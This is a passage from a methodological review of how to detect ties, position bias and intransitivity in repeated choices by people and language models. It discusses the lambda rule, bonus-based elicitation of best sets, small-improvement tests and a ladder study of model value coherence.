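Passing the mixture test after averaging is weak evidence because averaging pulls probabilities towards one half. With up to five options, any set of probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3 passes, and with seven options, probabilities close enough to one half still pass. Wasson and colleagues point out that if several sets of probabilities each fit a mixture, their average does too. Averaging can therefore turn failures into a pass, but it can never turn a group of passes into a failure.

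Averaging can either hide or create violations of the weak utility test. In one of their examples, the probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 in one set and 0.2, 0.9 and 0 in another. Each set fits a ranking, but their averages, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, form a cycle.

#### A cycle that appears in both orders

Averaging over orders doesn't hide every inconsistency. In the second block, the same three principles (authority, emotional care and loyalty) violated transitivity in both orders for GPT-5.2 and for DeepSeek. If the cycle runs in the same direction in both orders, the same principle in each pair is chosen with a probability above one half both times. Its average probability is then also above one half, so the cycle remains after averaging.

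A position premium that is equal in both orders can't cause such a cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c and c beats a in both orders. Adding the score gaps from a pair's two orders cancels the premium, so a must have a higher value than b, b than c, and c than a, which is impossible.

If the cycle reverses when the presentation order changes, position could still be the cause, provided the model favours the first situation in some pairs and the second in others. Wasson and colleagues list the three principles in the same sequence both times, which suggests that the cycle didn't reverse. The second block is therefore the best evidence of real inconsistency in their data, though the preferences in the cycle may be very slight.

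### Reporting order-decided pairs separately

A researcher can report the order-decided pairs separately instead of averaging over them. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Proves You Wrong*, which compared research proposals written by four language models. A fifth model judged 1,200 pairs of proposals in both orders and could answer A, B or "tie". The same proposal won both times in 950 pairs. In the other 250, the winner changed or the judge declared at least one tie. The researchers called these pairs "order-sensitive" and argued that a symmetric average would erase the information they contain.

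They ranked the four models using only the 950 stable pairs. The ranking stayed the same when they counted the other 250 as ties. Even when they assigned those 250 in the way most damaging to the ranking, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed above GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Only the order within each of these two groups could change depending on how the researcher treats the doubtful pairs.

The separate counts also show where the order-sensitive pairs are. They made up 72 of the 200 comparisons between the two highest-ranked models and 61 of the 200 between the two lowest-ranked, but only 16 of the 200 between the highest and the lowest. This pattern supports the idea that order matters most when options are close in value, and a single averaged score for each model would not have shown it.

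One answer in each order isn't enough to reliably identify a pair decided by order. In a benchmark from @LechMazur (2026), models compared two lightly edited versions of the same story, and the median model switched stories when the order was reversed in 45% of decisive cases. A model choosing at random would switch in 50%. The models also picked the first story 63% of the time on average, which random choice wouldn't explain, but telling chance from position in any particular pair requires repeated answers in each order.

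Excluding the pairs decided by presentation order makes the remaining choices look more decisive than the full record, because the close calls are gone. It can also leave too little to test. In the example with values of 2, 1 and 0, only the choice of x over z remains, so y cannot be ranked from the remaining data. A low cycle rate among stable pairs therefore means little unless the researcher also reports how many pairs were excluded.

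A cycle among stable pairs is much stronger evidence of inconsistency than a cycle in a record with one order per pair. It cannot come from exact ties that the model breaks by position, or from a premium that is the same in both orders. The remaining explanations are a real cyclic preference, chance when there are few samples, and a bias that follows the option when the order changes, such as a bias toward a fixed label or certain words.

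## Can ties be inferred from repeated choices?

A single answer can't reveal a tie, but a chooser who picks A about half the time and B the other half may well value them equally. Balakrishnan and colleagues used this idea to develop a method for estimating the choice correspondence, the full set of best options on each menu, from repeated choices. A researcher can then allow for ties without every record of choices automatically passing the test. The result depends on a cut-off the researcher chooses and, with a language model, on varying the prompt between samples.

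### The lambda rule

Suppose first that the researcher knows the exact probability of each choice. An option x on a menu S counts as one of the best if

P(x, S) ≥ λ · (the highest probability of any option in S)

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. If someone takes a 50% of the time, b 30% and c 20%, a λ of 0.5 puts the cut-off at 25%. Then a and b count as best, and the choices of c count as mistakes. With λ = 1 only a counts, and with λ = 0 every option that the person ever takes counts. On a menu of two options, the rule amounts to a minimum share of λ/(1 + λ), which is one third when λ is 0.5.

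Peter Fishburn studied this family of rules in 1978. Balakrishnan and colleagues prove that they are the only rules that meet four conditions:

- The set of best options on a menu depends only on the choice probabilities for that menu.
- If a 30% share is enough for an option to count as best in one pair, a share of 30% or more is enough in any other pair.
- If both options in a pair count as best while the smaller share moves towards some limit above zero, both still count at the limit.
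- Suppose y is the most frequent choice on a large menu, and x is half as likely as y both there and when the two appear alone. Then x counts as best on both menus or on neither. The same applies to any other ratio.

The first three conditions give every pair the same cut-off, and the fourth extends it to larger menus, but none of them specifies a value for λ.

### Allowing for sampling error

Researchers can't observe choice probabilities directly, only counts. For pairs, Balakrishnan and colleagues use a binomial test that keeps an option unless its count is too low to be plausibly due to chance. With λ = 1, the test checks whether the option's true share could be one half. A fair coin lands heads five times or fewer in 20 flips 2.1% of the time, and six times or fewer 5.8% of the time. At the usual 5% significance level, the test therefore drops an option chosen five times out of 20 and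 keeps one chosen six times.

| λ | Cut-off share in a pair | Appearances needed in 6 choices | In 20 choices | In 50 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 23% | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 41% | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 6 | 19 |

The test is biased towards including options. At the 5% level, there is at least a 90% chance that the inferred set for a pair contains every option that meets the true cut-off. This guarantee assumes that the choices are independent and their probabilities stay the same.

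### Three invented choosers

The next table gives invented counts for three choosers who each answer 20 times per pair. With λ = 1, an option must appear at least six times to count as best.

| Chooser | x against y | y against z | x against z | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | 12–8 | 11–9 | 7–13 | All three tie |
| Cyclic | 18–2 | 19–1 | 2–18 | x beats y, y beats z, z beats x |
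| Borderline | 13–7 | 13–7 | 16–4 | x ties y, y ties z, x beats z |

Under a majority vote, the first chooser's preferences form a cycle, since x beats y, y beats z and z beats x. Under the lambda rule, all three pairs are ties, which a utility function can explain by giving the three options the same number. The second chooser's preferences still form a cycle under the lambda rule, because the choices are much too lopsided to come from coin flips, and no utility function can explain that cycle.

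The third chooser fails too, because ties in a ranking have to be transitive. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe failures like this as violations of WARP, although they are testing whether a ranking with ties fits the pairs. As with strict cycles, the pairs alone can't violate WARP. But if the chooser also had to pick from x, y and z together, every set of best options would violate it. Including x would require including y, which ties with x, and including y would require including z, which ties with y. But z can't be among the best when x is available, because x beats it.

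Yet a noisy utility maximiser would typically produce about the same borderline counts. Under logistic choice with utilities of 1.4, 0.7 and 0, the expected splits are close to 13–7, 13–7 and 16–4. With 20 samples per pair, this chooser would fail the test about half the time, because the test often wrongly classifies the two smaller gaps as ties but usually detects the larger one. With 50 samples per pair, the failure rate falls to about 8%.

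More samples help only if λ is high enough. Under logistic choice, the rule treats two options as tied whenever their utilities differ by at most ln(1/λ), which is 1.2 when λ is 0.3. At that setting, the gaps of 0.7 count as ties but the gap of 1.4 does not, so this chooser would fail the test even with unlimited data.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, offer another explanation for this pattern. They consider someone who splits evenly between x and y and between x and z, but always takes y over z. No complete ranking fits these choices, and they think it more reasonable to suppose that the person can't compare x with the other two. They count two options as tied only if both compare in the same way with every third option. The borderline chooser's x and y fail this test, since x beats z while y only ties with it. We can't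 tell from the frequencies whether this chooser finds some options incomparable or is just noisy about small differences.

### What the method finds in people

Balakrishnan and colleagues applied the rule to an experiment on cyclic choice. In 1969 Amos Tversky asked eight people to choose between every pair of five gambles, 20 times per pair. Neighboring gambles had similar chances of winning but visibly different prizes, which Tversky expected to produce cycles. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober repeated the experiment with 18 more people in 2011. Of the 26 participants, 14 violated weak stochastic transitivity when the researchers treated the observed frequencies as the true choice probabilities.

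The last column of the table gives the pass rate that a fair coin would achieve on the same ten pairs.

| λ | People whose inferred choices fit a ranking with ties, of 26 | Of the 14 who violated weak stochastic transitivity | Pass rate of a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 14 | 8 | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 5 | over 99% |
| 0.7 | 10 | 2 | 89% |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 66% |

Allowing for ties therefore reclassifies many people as transitive whom Tversky's approach would call intransitive, but only at low values of λ. It also classifies some people as intransitive who would pass under Tversky's approach. At λ = 0, seven people failed although their frequencies satisfied weak stochastic transitivity. Someone who chose x over y and y over z 19 times out of 20, and x over z all 20 times, would fail this way, because a single stray choice creates a tie at λ = 0.

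A pass proves little, because someone with no preferences who chose by flipping a coin would usually pass, and more often than these participants did. Failures are more informative, because a coin almost never fails when λ is 0.5 or less. The participants who failed at those values therefore weren't simply indifferent between all the gambles.

#### Choices from three options

For larger menus, the test subtracts λ times the count of an option's most frequent rival from the option's own count, and drops the option if the result is too low to be plausibly due to chance. Balakrishnan and colleagues applied this to a 1972 experiment by Tversky, in which eight people chose from pairs 20 times and from trios 30 times. One person chose gamble x over gamble z 7 times out of 20, which is a tie at λ = 0.6. When gamble y was added, the same person chose x twice, y 13 times and z 15 times. The score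 for x is 2 − 0.6 × 15 = −7, which is just low enough for the test to drop x. So x is as good as z in the pair but not in the trio, which violates WARP. At this λ, three of the eight people violated WARP in at least one of the three kinds of choice they faced.

Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, ran a larger experiment in which 308 people saw 15 menus of lotteries five times each. They treated every lottery a person ever chose from a menu as one of the best, which corresponds to λ = 0. For 80 people (26%), a ranking explained all 75 decisions, and 46 of those rankings had to include ties. Many of the others violated transitivity, but none had a cycle in which they made the same choice from each pair all five times.

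Some of the apparent ties may have been early mistakes. When Dohmen and Gerasimou analysed each round separately, a ranking without ties fitted 34% of people in the first round and 57.5% in the fifth, although they received no feedback. This conflicts with the binomial test's assumption that choice probabilities stay the same across rounds. A language model that starts a new conversation for each question can't learn from earlier rounds, so the assumption is more plausible in that case.

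### Too few samples, or too many pairs

With six answers per pair, every split except 6–0 counts as a tie, whatever λ is. Suppose someone's choices follow a cycle, with x chosen over y, y over z and z over x, each 80% of the time. With six answers per pair, all three pairs would look tied about 40% of the time, and the person would pass the test. With 20 answers per pair and λ = 1, they would pass less than 1% of the time.

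In 1959, Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned that reading every inconsistency as a tie "would probably make indifference all-pervasive", as Dohmen and Gerasimou recount. Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest a higher λ for small samples, but with only six answers even λ = 1 makes no difference.

A long list of options creates the opposite risk. With 20 samples and λ = 1, each tied pair has about a 4% chance of looking like a strict preference. Someone who flips a coin between three tied options therefore fails about 12% of the time, compared with 40% for weak stochastic transitivity on the raw frequencies. With ten tied options, which form 45 pairs, the failure rate rises to about 85%. Lowering λ to 0.5 reduces that rate to about 2%, but turns more weak preferences into ties.

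### Choosing lambda

Balakrishnan and colleagues let the researcher choose λ. They recommend a high value when mistakes are likely, such as under time pressure, and a low one when even rare choices may be genuine. Whether a chooser passes the test can depend entirely on λ. The cyclic chooser in the invented example fails at λ = 1, 0.5 and 0.3, but passes at 0.1 because every option is chosen at least once and so counts as tied.

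A low λ can also produce implausible ties. Ok and Tserenjigmid give the example of someone who chooses x over y 99% of the time. If every option with a positive probability counts as best, x and y are tied, but it is more natural to think that the person prefers x and occasionally chooses y by mistake. They therefore treat passing at λ = 0 as necessary but not sufficient for showing that ties alone explain someone's random choices.

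For a language model, the meaning of λ depends on the temperature. If the logits of two answer tokens differ by 1, the model chooses the less likely token 37% as often as the other at temperature 1, but only 14% as often at temperature 0.5. With λ = 0.3, the two options are tied at temperature 1 but not at temperature 0.5.

#### Duplicate options

Duplicate options can change the result even when the researcher knows the exact probabilities. In an example from Balakrishnan and colleagues, a person chooses x 20% of the time and y 80%. When the researcher adds an identical copy of y, the person chooses each copy 40% of the time and x still 20%. With λ = 0.4, the cut-off for counting as best falls from 32% to 16%, so x counts as best only on the larger menu. The person then seems to violate WARP, although their preferences haven't changed. Including two paraphrases of the same outcome in a language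 model's menu could have the same effect.

### Why the prompt has to vary

Repeating one prompt 20 times measures how the model responds to that prompt, including any position bias. For most of the models that Buchanan and Foster tested on identical portfolios, the less favoured letter would appear less than once in 20 samples on average. The lambda rule at λ = 1 would then classify the responses as a strict preference between two identical portfolios, and more samples would make this mistake look more certain.

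Showing each pair in both orders cancels out a consistent position bias, but labels and wording need to vary too. If a researcher uses two wordings and both happen to favour x, the model may choose x all 20 times, but its answers are closer to two independent observations than to 20.

A better design randomizes the order, labels and wording for every sample. The model then has the same overall probability of choosing x each time, and its answers are independent, as the binomial test requires. At temperature zero, this variation is also the only practical source of information about ties.

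### Checking every lambda at once

In *Measuring Stochastic Rationality*, Ok and Tserenjigmid check every value of λ from 0 to 1 instead of choosing one. Their index is the share of that range in which the inferred choices are consistent, and they call a chooser "maximally rational" if the choices are consistent at every value.

They also let people find options incomparable, so strict preferences have to be transitive but apparent ties do not. Otherwise, they argue, the index would penalise sensible behaviour. For example, someone torn between trips to Paris and Rome might flip a coin to decide, and still do so after a $1 discount on Paris, yet always choose the discounted Paris trip over the full-price one. If preferences had to be complete, this traveller would fail at every λ.

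The borderline chooser in the invented example has the same pattern and scores a perfect 1, while the cyclic chooser scores 0.11. The tied chooser scores only 0.67 because the small majorities in its counts form a cycle and the index doesn't allow for sampling error. It would score 1 if its choices were split exactly 50–50. A researcher who calculates the index from small samples will underrate some choosers with ties.

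When the data cover every pair of options, being maximally rational is almost the same as satisfying moderate stochastic transitivity. So the violations of strong stochastic transitivity that Chawla and colleagues found in language models don't necessarily lower the index. In the data from the two gamble experiments, Ok and Tserenjigmid found that 9 of the 26 people were maximally rational and 3 scored below 0.2.

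The index is much less useful when choices never vary, because then λ makes no difference and the score must be 0 or 1. A single cycle would give a language model at temperature zero a score of 0, even if position bias among tied options had caused the cycle.

#### Breaking ties consistently across menus

When the data include menus of different sizes, Ok and Tserenjigmid require consistent tie-breaking. If x and y are tied and the chooser picks x more often than y from one menu, they must also pick x more often than y from any smaller menu within it that contains both. Splitting choices evenly between tied options meets this requirement, and so does breaking ties by a fixed ranking.

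A habit of choosing by position may lower a language model's score even when its values are consistent. Suppose x and y are tied above z, and the model picks whichever of x and y is second in the list 80% of the time. If the pair appears as (x, y), y gets 80%. If the full menu appears as (z, x, y), x gets 80% and y gets 20%. For any λ above 0.25, the best option is y on the small menu and x on the large one, so the model scores 0.25. Shuffling the list for every sample would make both splits 50–50 and raise the score to 1.

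The requirement is stricter than utility maximisation, which puts no limits on how someone chooses between equally good options. A low score on nested menus may therefore result from inconsistent tie-breaking rather than inconsistent values.

### Has anyone tried this on language models?

No published study appears to have applied the lambda rule or the index to a language model. *Sparks of Rationality*, for example, asks each question twice with the options swapped but does not allow for ties.

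Some existing results can still be translated into the lambda rule. The choice probabilities that Wasson and colleagues published contain no sampling error, and their weak utility test is the same as the lambda rule at λ = 1, except when a probability is exactly one half. The 36 of 60 sets of moral choices that passed the weak utility test would therefore pass the rule at λ = 1, unless they contain exact splits. In the 8 sets that passed the high-certainty test, the less likely answer never had a probability above 10%, so those sets would pass at every λ above 1/9. Some of the 24 failures might be ties at a lower λ. A researcher could check this without new model runs, but would first have to average the two presentation orders within each block.

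The gamble study by Song and colleagues could be compared directly with Tversky's experiment on people, because it used gambles from that experiment and also collected 20 answers per pair. But the study reused random seeds, so its answers aren't fully independent, which is an obstacle to the comparison.

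## Can the question be changed so that ties show?

A forced choice hides ties because the chooser can name only one option. Researchers can let the chooser name several, or they can make one option slightly better and see whether the answer changes. Economists have worked on both methods for studying people, and one research group has tested language models with a version of the second.

### Naming several options

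Letting people name several options isn't enough to reveal a tie, because someone who likes x and y equally loses nothing by naming only x. Bouacida therefore pays a small bonus for every option named. The chooser names as many options as they like, then receives the bonus and one of the named options, drawn at random by a computer. If x and y are tied, naming both earns more money, and the chooser is equally happy with either option. If x is clearly better, naming y as well risks ending up with y.

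The bonus can also tempt people to name slightly worse options, so Bouacida asks about each menu with and without it. In theory, people name only best options without the bonus but may leave some out, while with the bonus they name all the best options and may add a few that are nearly as good. If the two answers match, each is therefore exactly the set of best options.

Bouacida tried this with 214 people in Paris, who chose between four paid tasks: adding numbers, correcting spelling, memorising letters and copying letters. The eleven menus covered every combination of two or more tasks. The bonus was one cent times the share of the menu a person named, so naming both tasks in a pair earned one cent and naming one earned half a cent. At the end, each person spent three minutes on a task drawn from one of their answers. For comparison, 51 participants had to name exactly one task from each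 menu.

Of all the answers, 54% contained several tasks. The table shows how many people satisfied WARP under the strict reading, which treats any task left out as worse than the ones chosen.

| Record | People | Satisfied WARP |
|---|---|---|
| Forced single choices | 51 | 57% |
| Several allowed, no bonus | 180 | 44% |
| Several allowed, one-cent bonus | 180 | 40% |
| Best sets fully identified (both answers always matched) | 33 | 97% |
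| Best sets partly identified (bonus only ever added tasks) | 72 | 92% |

The 97% is less impressive than it looks because these 33 people, who gave the same answer twice on all eleven menus, were probably more consistent than the others to begin with. The 92% comes from an easier test, which people passed if *any* sets between their two answers satisfied WARP. With the bonus, the other 75 people left out at least one task they had named without it, although typically on only about two menus.

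The bonus also created new ties. Among people who satisfied WARP, the average number of tied pairs, out of six, was 1.65 without the bonus and 2.89 with it. In Bouacida's regression, the bonus added less than half a tie for people who had practised each task, but about 1.8 ties for people who had read only a short description, apparently because a cent was enough to outweigh their vague preferences.

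### Why did fewer people pass?

Allowing ties didn't restore consistency by itself. With the bonus, 40% of people passed, compared with 57% under forced choice. That gap is barely statistically significant, and the gap between 44% and 57% isn't significant. But the lower pass rates are surprising if forced choice was the main cause of the violations.

One reason is that the test is much harder to pass when people can name several options. Someone who names x and y from a pair, then only x when z is added, violates WARP, because y was as good as x on the first menu but not on the second. Under forced choice, the same person might name x both times and pass. With four options and eleven menus, 20,736 records of single choices are possible, and 24 of them fit a ranking. If people can name sets, about 26 million records are possible, and only 75 fit a ranking with ties. Random answers would pass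 once in 864 attempts under forced choice, but only once in about 350,000 when every set is allowed.

The failures had a pattern, however. Bouacida also tested a model in which people have a stable ranking and name everything close enough to the best, with a cutoff that can change from menu to menu. It explained 91% of the records with the bonus, although it allows at most 1.9% of all possible records. There are 24 rankings of the four tasks and, for each ranking, 20,736 ways to set the cutoffs across the menus, which gives at most 497,664 records. Many people therefore seem to have known which tasks they liked better without having a fixed standard for which ones to name. A language model that can name several options might have the same problem.

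### Indifferent or undecided?

Someone may name two options because they are equally good or because they can't compare them. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, tried to separate these cases. The 273 participants chose from 50 menus of gift cards and could name several options each time. One group could also put off a choice for a small fee. Gerasimou compared each person's answers with three rules:

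- **Utility maximisation:** name all the best options, and never defer.
- **Dominant choice:** name the options that are at least as good as everything else on the menu, and defer if there are none.
- **Undominated choice:** name every option that nothing else on the menu beats.

Under dominant choice, a person names both options if they are tied but defers if the person can't compare them. Under undominated choice, the person names both in either case, so telling a tie from incomparability requires a third option. If x and y are tied, any option better than x must also be better than y, but it need not be if x and y are incomparable.

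One of the three rules explained the answers of 56% of participants to within about 10%. Utility maximisation fitted best for 34% of participants, and the two rules with incomplete preferences fitted best for 22%. Nearly 80% of the participants whose answers a rule explained had at least one tie. Among those with incomplete preferences, almost two thirds had both ties and incomparable pairs.

People may defer for reasons other than indecision. Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, notes that all the options may be unattractive or there may be too many of them. Deferral can also make the remaining choices look more consistent. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022), in *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, found that people who could defer at a small cost were generally more consistent when they did choose. In an earlier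 version of that work, which Bouacida cites, 73% of them satisfied WARP, compared with 54% of people who had to choose. Some of this improvement may come from people skipping close choices, just as excluding pairs decided by order makes a language model look more decisive.

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) makes the related objection that forced comparisons give a choice made under conflict or indifference the same weight as a decisive judgment, even though people can report that they are undecided.

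### What could replace the bonus for a language model?

A researcher can't give a language model a cent, so the simplest substitute is to offer "equally good" as an answer. But the model has no particular incentive to choose it. Models also differ in how readily they use such answers, which Hosseini and colleagues found when they allowed the answer "uncertain". The number of "equally good" answers may therefore depend as much on a model's answering habits as on how many options are tied.

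The researcher could also write the bonus into the outcomes, by telling the model that if it names both A and B, one of them will happen at random and a charity will receive a dollar. This works only if the model's choices favour the donation, which the researcher can check by offering a choice between A alone and A plus the donation. The model might also name only one option because its choices disfavour outcomes that depend on chance, so the researcher would need to test that too.

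A developer could make the bonus real by rewarding the model during training for each option it names. But training changes the model, so the resulting answers might reveal little about the preferences it had before.

Gerasimou used a penalty instead of a bonus in one of the gift-card experiments. Participants started with £2.40. At the end, they saw one of their menus again and picked a final gift. They lost half the money if they picked something they hadn't named earlier. If they had named everything, the experimenter picked for them at random. A researcher could use part of this design without money by asking a model to name all the best options, then asking for a single choice from the same menu in many new conversations. If the model often chose something it had left out, it had probably named too few options.

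### Adding a small improvement

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested another way to detect a tie, as Danan recounts. If someone values A and B equally, adding any amount of money to either option, however small, should make them choose that option. If they strictly prefer A, a small enough bonus on B won't change their choice.

Danan turned this into a theorem. He distinguishes what a person likes from what they choose, and assumes that whenever they like one option strictly better, they choose it. He also assumes that their likings are complete and continuous, and that every option has a slightly better one close to it. Under these conditions, the person likes A at least as much as B exactly when they choose A, or options arbitrarily close to A, over B. So if A and B are tied and the person chooses A, the slightest improvement to B reverses the choice.

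The shopper in the earlier example compares bundles by total quantity and then by the amount of the first good, so they choose two apples and one pear over one apple and two pears. Adding even a hundredth of a pear to the second bundle reverses the choice, so the bundles count as tied under the theorem. But the choices could also reflect a real secondary preference for apples, which Danan's continuity assumption rules out.

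No experiment can add an infinitely small bonus. If a one-cent bonus on either option makes the person choose it, the two options differ by less than a cent in value but may not be exactly tied.

The table shows what to expect when A+ and B+ are slightly improved versions of A and B.

| Attitude | A or B? | A+ or B? | A or B+? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clearly better | A | A+ | A |
| Tied | Either | A+ | B+ |
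| B clearly better | B | B | B+ |
| Incomparable, or difference too small to notice | Either | Either | Either |

The last row is hard to recognise under forced choice because "either" can produce the same answers as any other row. Researchers therefore need repeated answers or a way for the chooser to report no preference.

#### Position bias can hide the effect

With language models, the effect of an option's position can also outweigh the improvement. Suppose A and B are tied, being listed first adds 2 logits, and improving A to A+ adds 0.5. A+ leads by 2.5 logits when it is listed first, but B leads by 1.5 when B is listed first. At temperature zero the model chooses the first option both times, so the improvement seems to have no effect and the tie looks like incomparability.

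A larger improvement would overcome the position bias but make the test less precise. If it were worth 3 logits, the model would choose the improved option in both orders even when the other option was originally better by almost 1 logit.

If the logits are available, averaging them over both orders solves the problem. In the example, improving A to A+ raises its corrected lead over B from 0 to 0.5, the full value of the improvement. With one utility function and equal noise for every option, this increase should be the same as A+'s corrected lead over A. If it is much smaller, the model may not be comparing A and B on a single scale.

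### When the improvement makes no difference

Philosophers use the same idea to argue that some options are incomparable. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives Sartre's example of a student deciding whether to join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother. Neither option seems better to him. If the options were equal, being able to contribute slightly more to the war effort should make joining seem better. If it doesn't, they aren't equal.

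Wang argues that AI agents designed as optimisers can't recognise such cases. A system that scores each option by a weighted sum of objectives always ranks one option above the other or ranks them equal, so raising either option's score breaks a tie. Language models differ because they can describe a choice as hard without calculating such a sum.

An improvement may also make no difference because it is too small to notice. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1956 that people notice a difference in value only when it exceeds some threshold. Indifference is then intransitive, as in the example of sugar in coffee, which Luce also used. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, call this kind of indifference "thick". In standard random utility models, indifference is thin because any small change in utility breaks it.

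A chooser with a threshold can show the same pattern as Sartre's student. Suppose the chooser notices only differences greater than 1, and A, B and A+ are worth 0, 0.5 and 1.2. The chooser prefers A+ to A but has no preference between B and either of them.

A second improvement can tell a fixed threshold apart from incomparability. If A isn't noticeably worse than B, it is at most 1 below B. Two noticeable improvements raise A by more than 2, putting it more than 1 above B, so the chooser must prefer A. Incomparability has no such limit, and the student might remain undecided after several improvements. A strict preference for B could also remain after those improvements, so the researcher first has to establish that the chooser doesn't prefer B.

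In Bouacida's experiment, neither idea explained many of the failures. An ordinary ranking with ties fitted 40% of the records with the bonus. Models with a fixed threshold fitted 42%, as did a model that allowed incomparable options.

#### Can a cycle be rational?

The economist Michael Mandler argued in 2005 that incomplete preferences can make intransitive choices rational. He separated a person's judgments about what is better from the choices they make. We can reasonably expect the judgments to be transitive, but a person may have to choose between options they have no judgment about. Suppose someone judges A+ better than A but can't compare either with B. They may choose A over B one day and B over A+ the next. Together with their choice of A+ over A, these choices form a cycle, although none of them goes against the person's judgments.

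The person still has to avoid swapping A+ for B and then B for A, which would leave them worse off. In Mandler's account, they can do this by keeping what they have whenever they can't compare it with the alternative. A language model with no memory of earlier conversations can follow this rule if the prompt specifies which option it holds. In an ordinary forced choice between two outcomes, it holds neither, so the rule doesn't apply.

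### A ladder of improvements

Ajayi and colleagues, in a project of the Machine Intelligence Normative Theory (MINT) Lab, tested language models with a series of improvements. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, which made a ladder of seven tiers with the original at tier 4. In one ladder, a person's happiness for ten minutes rises from a faint flicker of contentment to the most intense joy they have ever felt.

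Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the 146 candidate ladders. The researchers kept 100, and in each of these GPT-5.5 had recovered the intended order exactly and chosen the better tier in at least 95% of direct comparisons. The candidates were also checked for steps that changed something other than the intended property. Only 9 of the 146 passed on all six steps, 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers did not drop ladders for being inconclusive.

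The main test compared every tier with 30 fixed statements, such as "1 alligator is saved from death". If a model has one utility function, better tiers should win at least as often as worse ones against the same statement. Each comparison's win rate came from 20 trials at temperature zero. Each model had 3,000 curves of seven win rates, and a curve failed if the win rate fell even once from one tier to the next better one.

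Across 16 model configurations, 59.5% of the curves never dipped. The table gives results for the six models tested both with and without reasoning. The middle columns show the share of curves with a statistically significant upward trend, and the last column shows how often the model chose the better of two tiers when comparing them directly.

| Model | No dips, without / with reasoning | Upward trend, without / with reasoning | Better tier chosen, without / with reasoning |
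|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% / 80% | 64% / 58% | 99% / 98% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 80% / 71% | 79% / 76% | 99% / 98% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% / 74% | 90% / 74% | 98% / 94% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% / 74% | 82% / 70% | 98% / 99% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% / 59% | 77% / 66% | 99% / 99% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% / 58% | 86% / 77% | 96% / 99% |

Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models' values are, and that reasoning helps more than size. Within the GPT-5.4 family, the medium-sized Mini scored higher than the full model, and reasoning improved all three models. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, however, did worse with reasoning.

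A model can also score well by not responding to the ladder. If a model always answered "A", it would choose each option exactly half the time at every tier when the two orders are pooled, so none of its curves would dip. A model that always preferred the fixed statement would have no dips either. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score with reasoning on but the fewest upward trends, and its average curves were notably flat. Reasoning made upward trends less common in all six models, so part of its benefit may come from flatter curves.

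The opposite problem probably affects GLM-4.5 Base, only 10% of whose curves had no dip. The researchers scored this model by the probabilities of its answers. If they used those probabilities as win rates, even a tiny fall counted as a dip, whereas a small change in probability often leaves a temperature-zero answer unchanged. The fact that 87% of the model's curves trended upward also suggests that many of the dips were small.

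### Which dips could a tie explain?

If only one tier is exactly tied with the fixed statement, the tie can't cause a dip, because the tiers below it lose, the tiers above it win, and the tied tier falls somewhere in between. Ties can cause a dip only if at least two tiers are tied with the fixed statement, and therefore with each other. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring tiers may be indistinguishable to the models.

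This can't explain most of GPT-5.4's failures, though. Without reasoning, it chose the better tier in every direct comparison, in both orders, on 70 of the 100 ladders. Yet 59% of its curves dipped, so even if every curve on the other 30 ladders dipped, at least 41% of the curves on these 70 must have dipped.

Near-ties are harder to rule out, and what they can explain depends on the kind of dip:

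| Win rate at one tier, then at the next | What it means |
|---|---|
| 90%, then 80% | The model prefers both tiers to the fixed statement, so there is no cycle |
| 100%, then 50% | The order may decide the second comparison, if position matters more there |
| 100%, then 0% | The model's choices form a cycle, but the preferences may still be very weak |

The study's main score counts all three as failures. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate incoherence with a cycle in which tier 4 beats tier 3, tier 3 beats the fixed statement, and the fixed statement beats tier 4. That requires the win rate to fall from above one half to below it. The study defines a measure of such crossings but doesn't report it in its tables, so the number of real cycles is unknown.

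The researchers argue that the models' choices were decisive because win rates were near 0 or 1. At temperature zero, such win rates don't show that the preferences were strong. Suppose tier 4 leads the fixed statement by 0.1 logits. Tier 5 should lead by 0.4, but pairing its wording with that particular statement lowers its score by 0.6, so it trails by 0.2. Without position bias, tier 4 wins all 20 trials and tier 5 loses all 20. At temperature 1, the same scores would give win rates of about 52% and 45%. No single utility function fits these choices exactly, but the inconsistency is small.

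Wording could plausibly have such effects. On the happiness ladder, tier 4 is the original sentence, "A human is happy for ten minutes", while tier 3 describes a milder happiness in more detail. When a model compares the two directly, the difference in happiness stands out. When it compares either one with an alligator's life, the amount of detail may matter more. GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose tier 4 over the alligator's life less often than it chose tier 3, and it chose tier 7 less often than tier 6.

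A fixed threshold can't explain both of those falls if each tier is noticeably better than the one below. At most two neighbouring tiers can then be too close in value to the fixed statement for the model to notice a difference, which allows only one fall. Incomparability could explain both, because a model with no settled way to weigh human happiness against an alligator's life might answer arbitrarily at several tiers while still preferring more happiness to less.

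Ajayi and colleagues also argue that noise would affect all subjects equally, whereas the models did much better on some than on others. With reasoning on, an average of 89% of curves had no dips for life and species, compared with 43% for religion and 39% for personal freedom. But near-ties may be more common in some subjects than in others, because some ladders may lie far above or below most of the fixed statements. The comparison also rests on only four ladders for life and species, three for personal freedom and one for religion.

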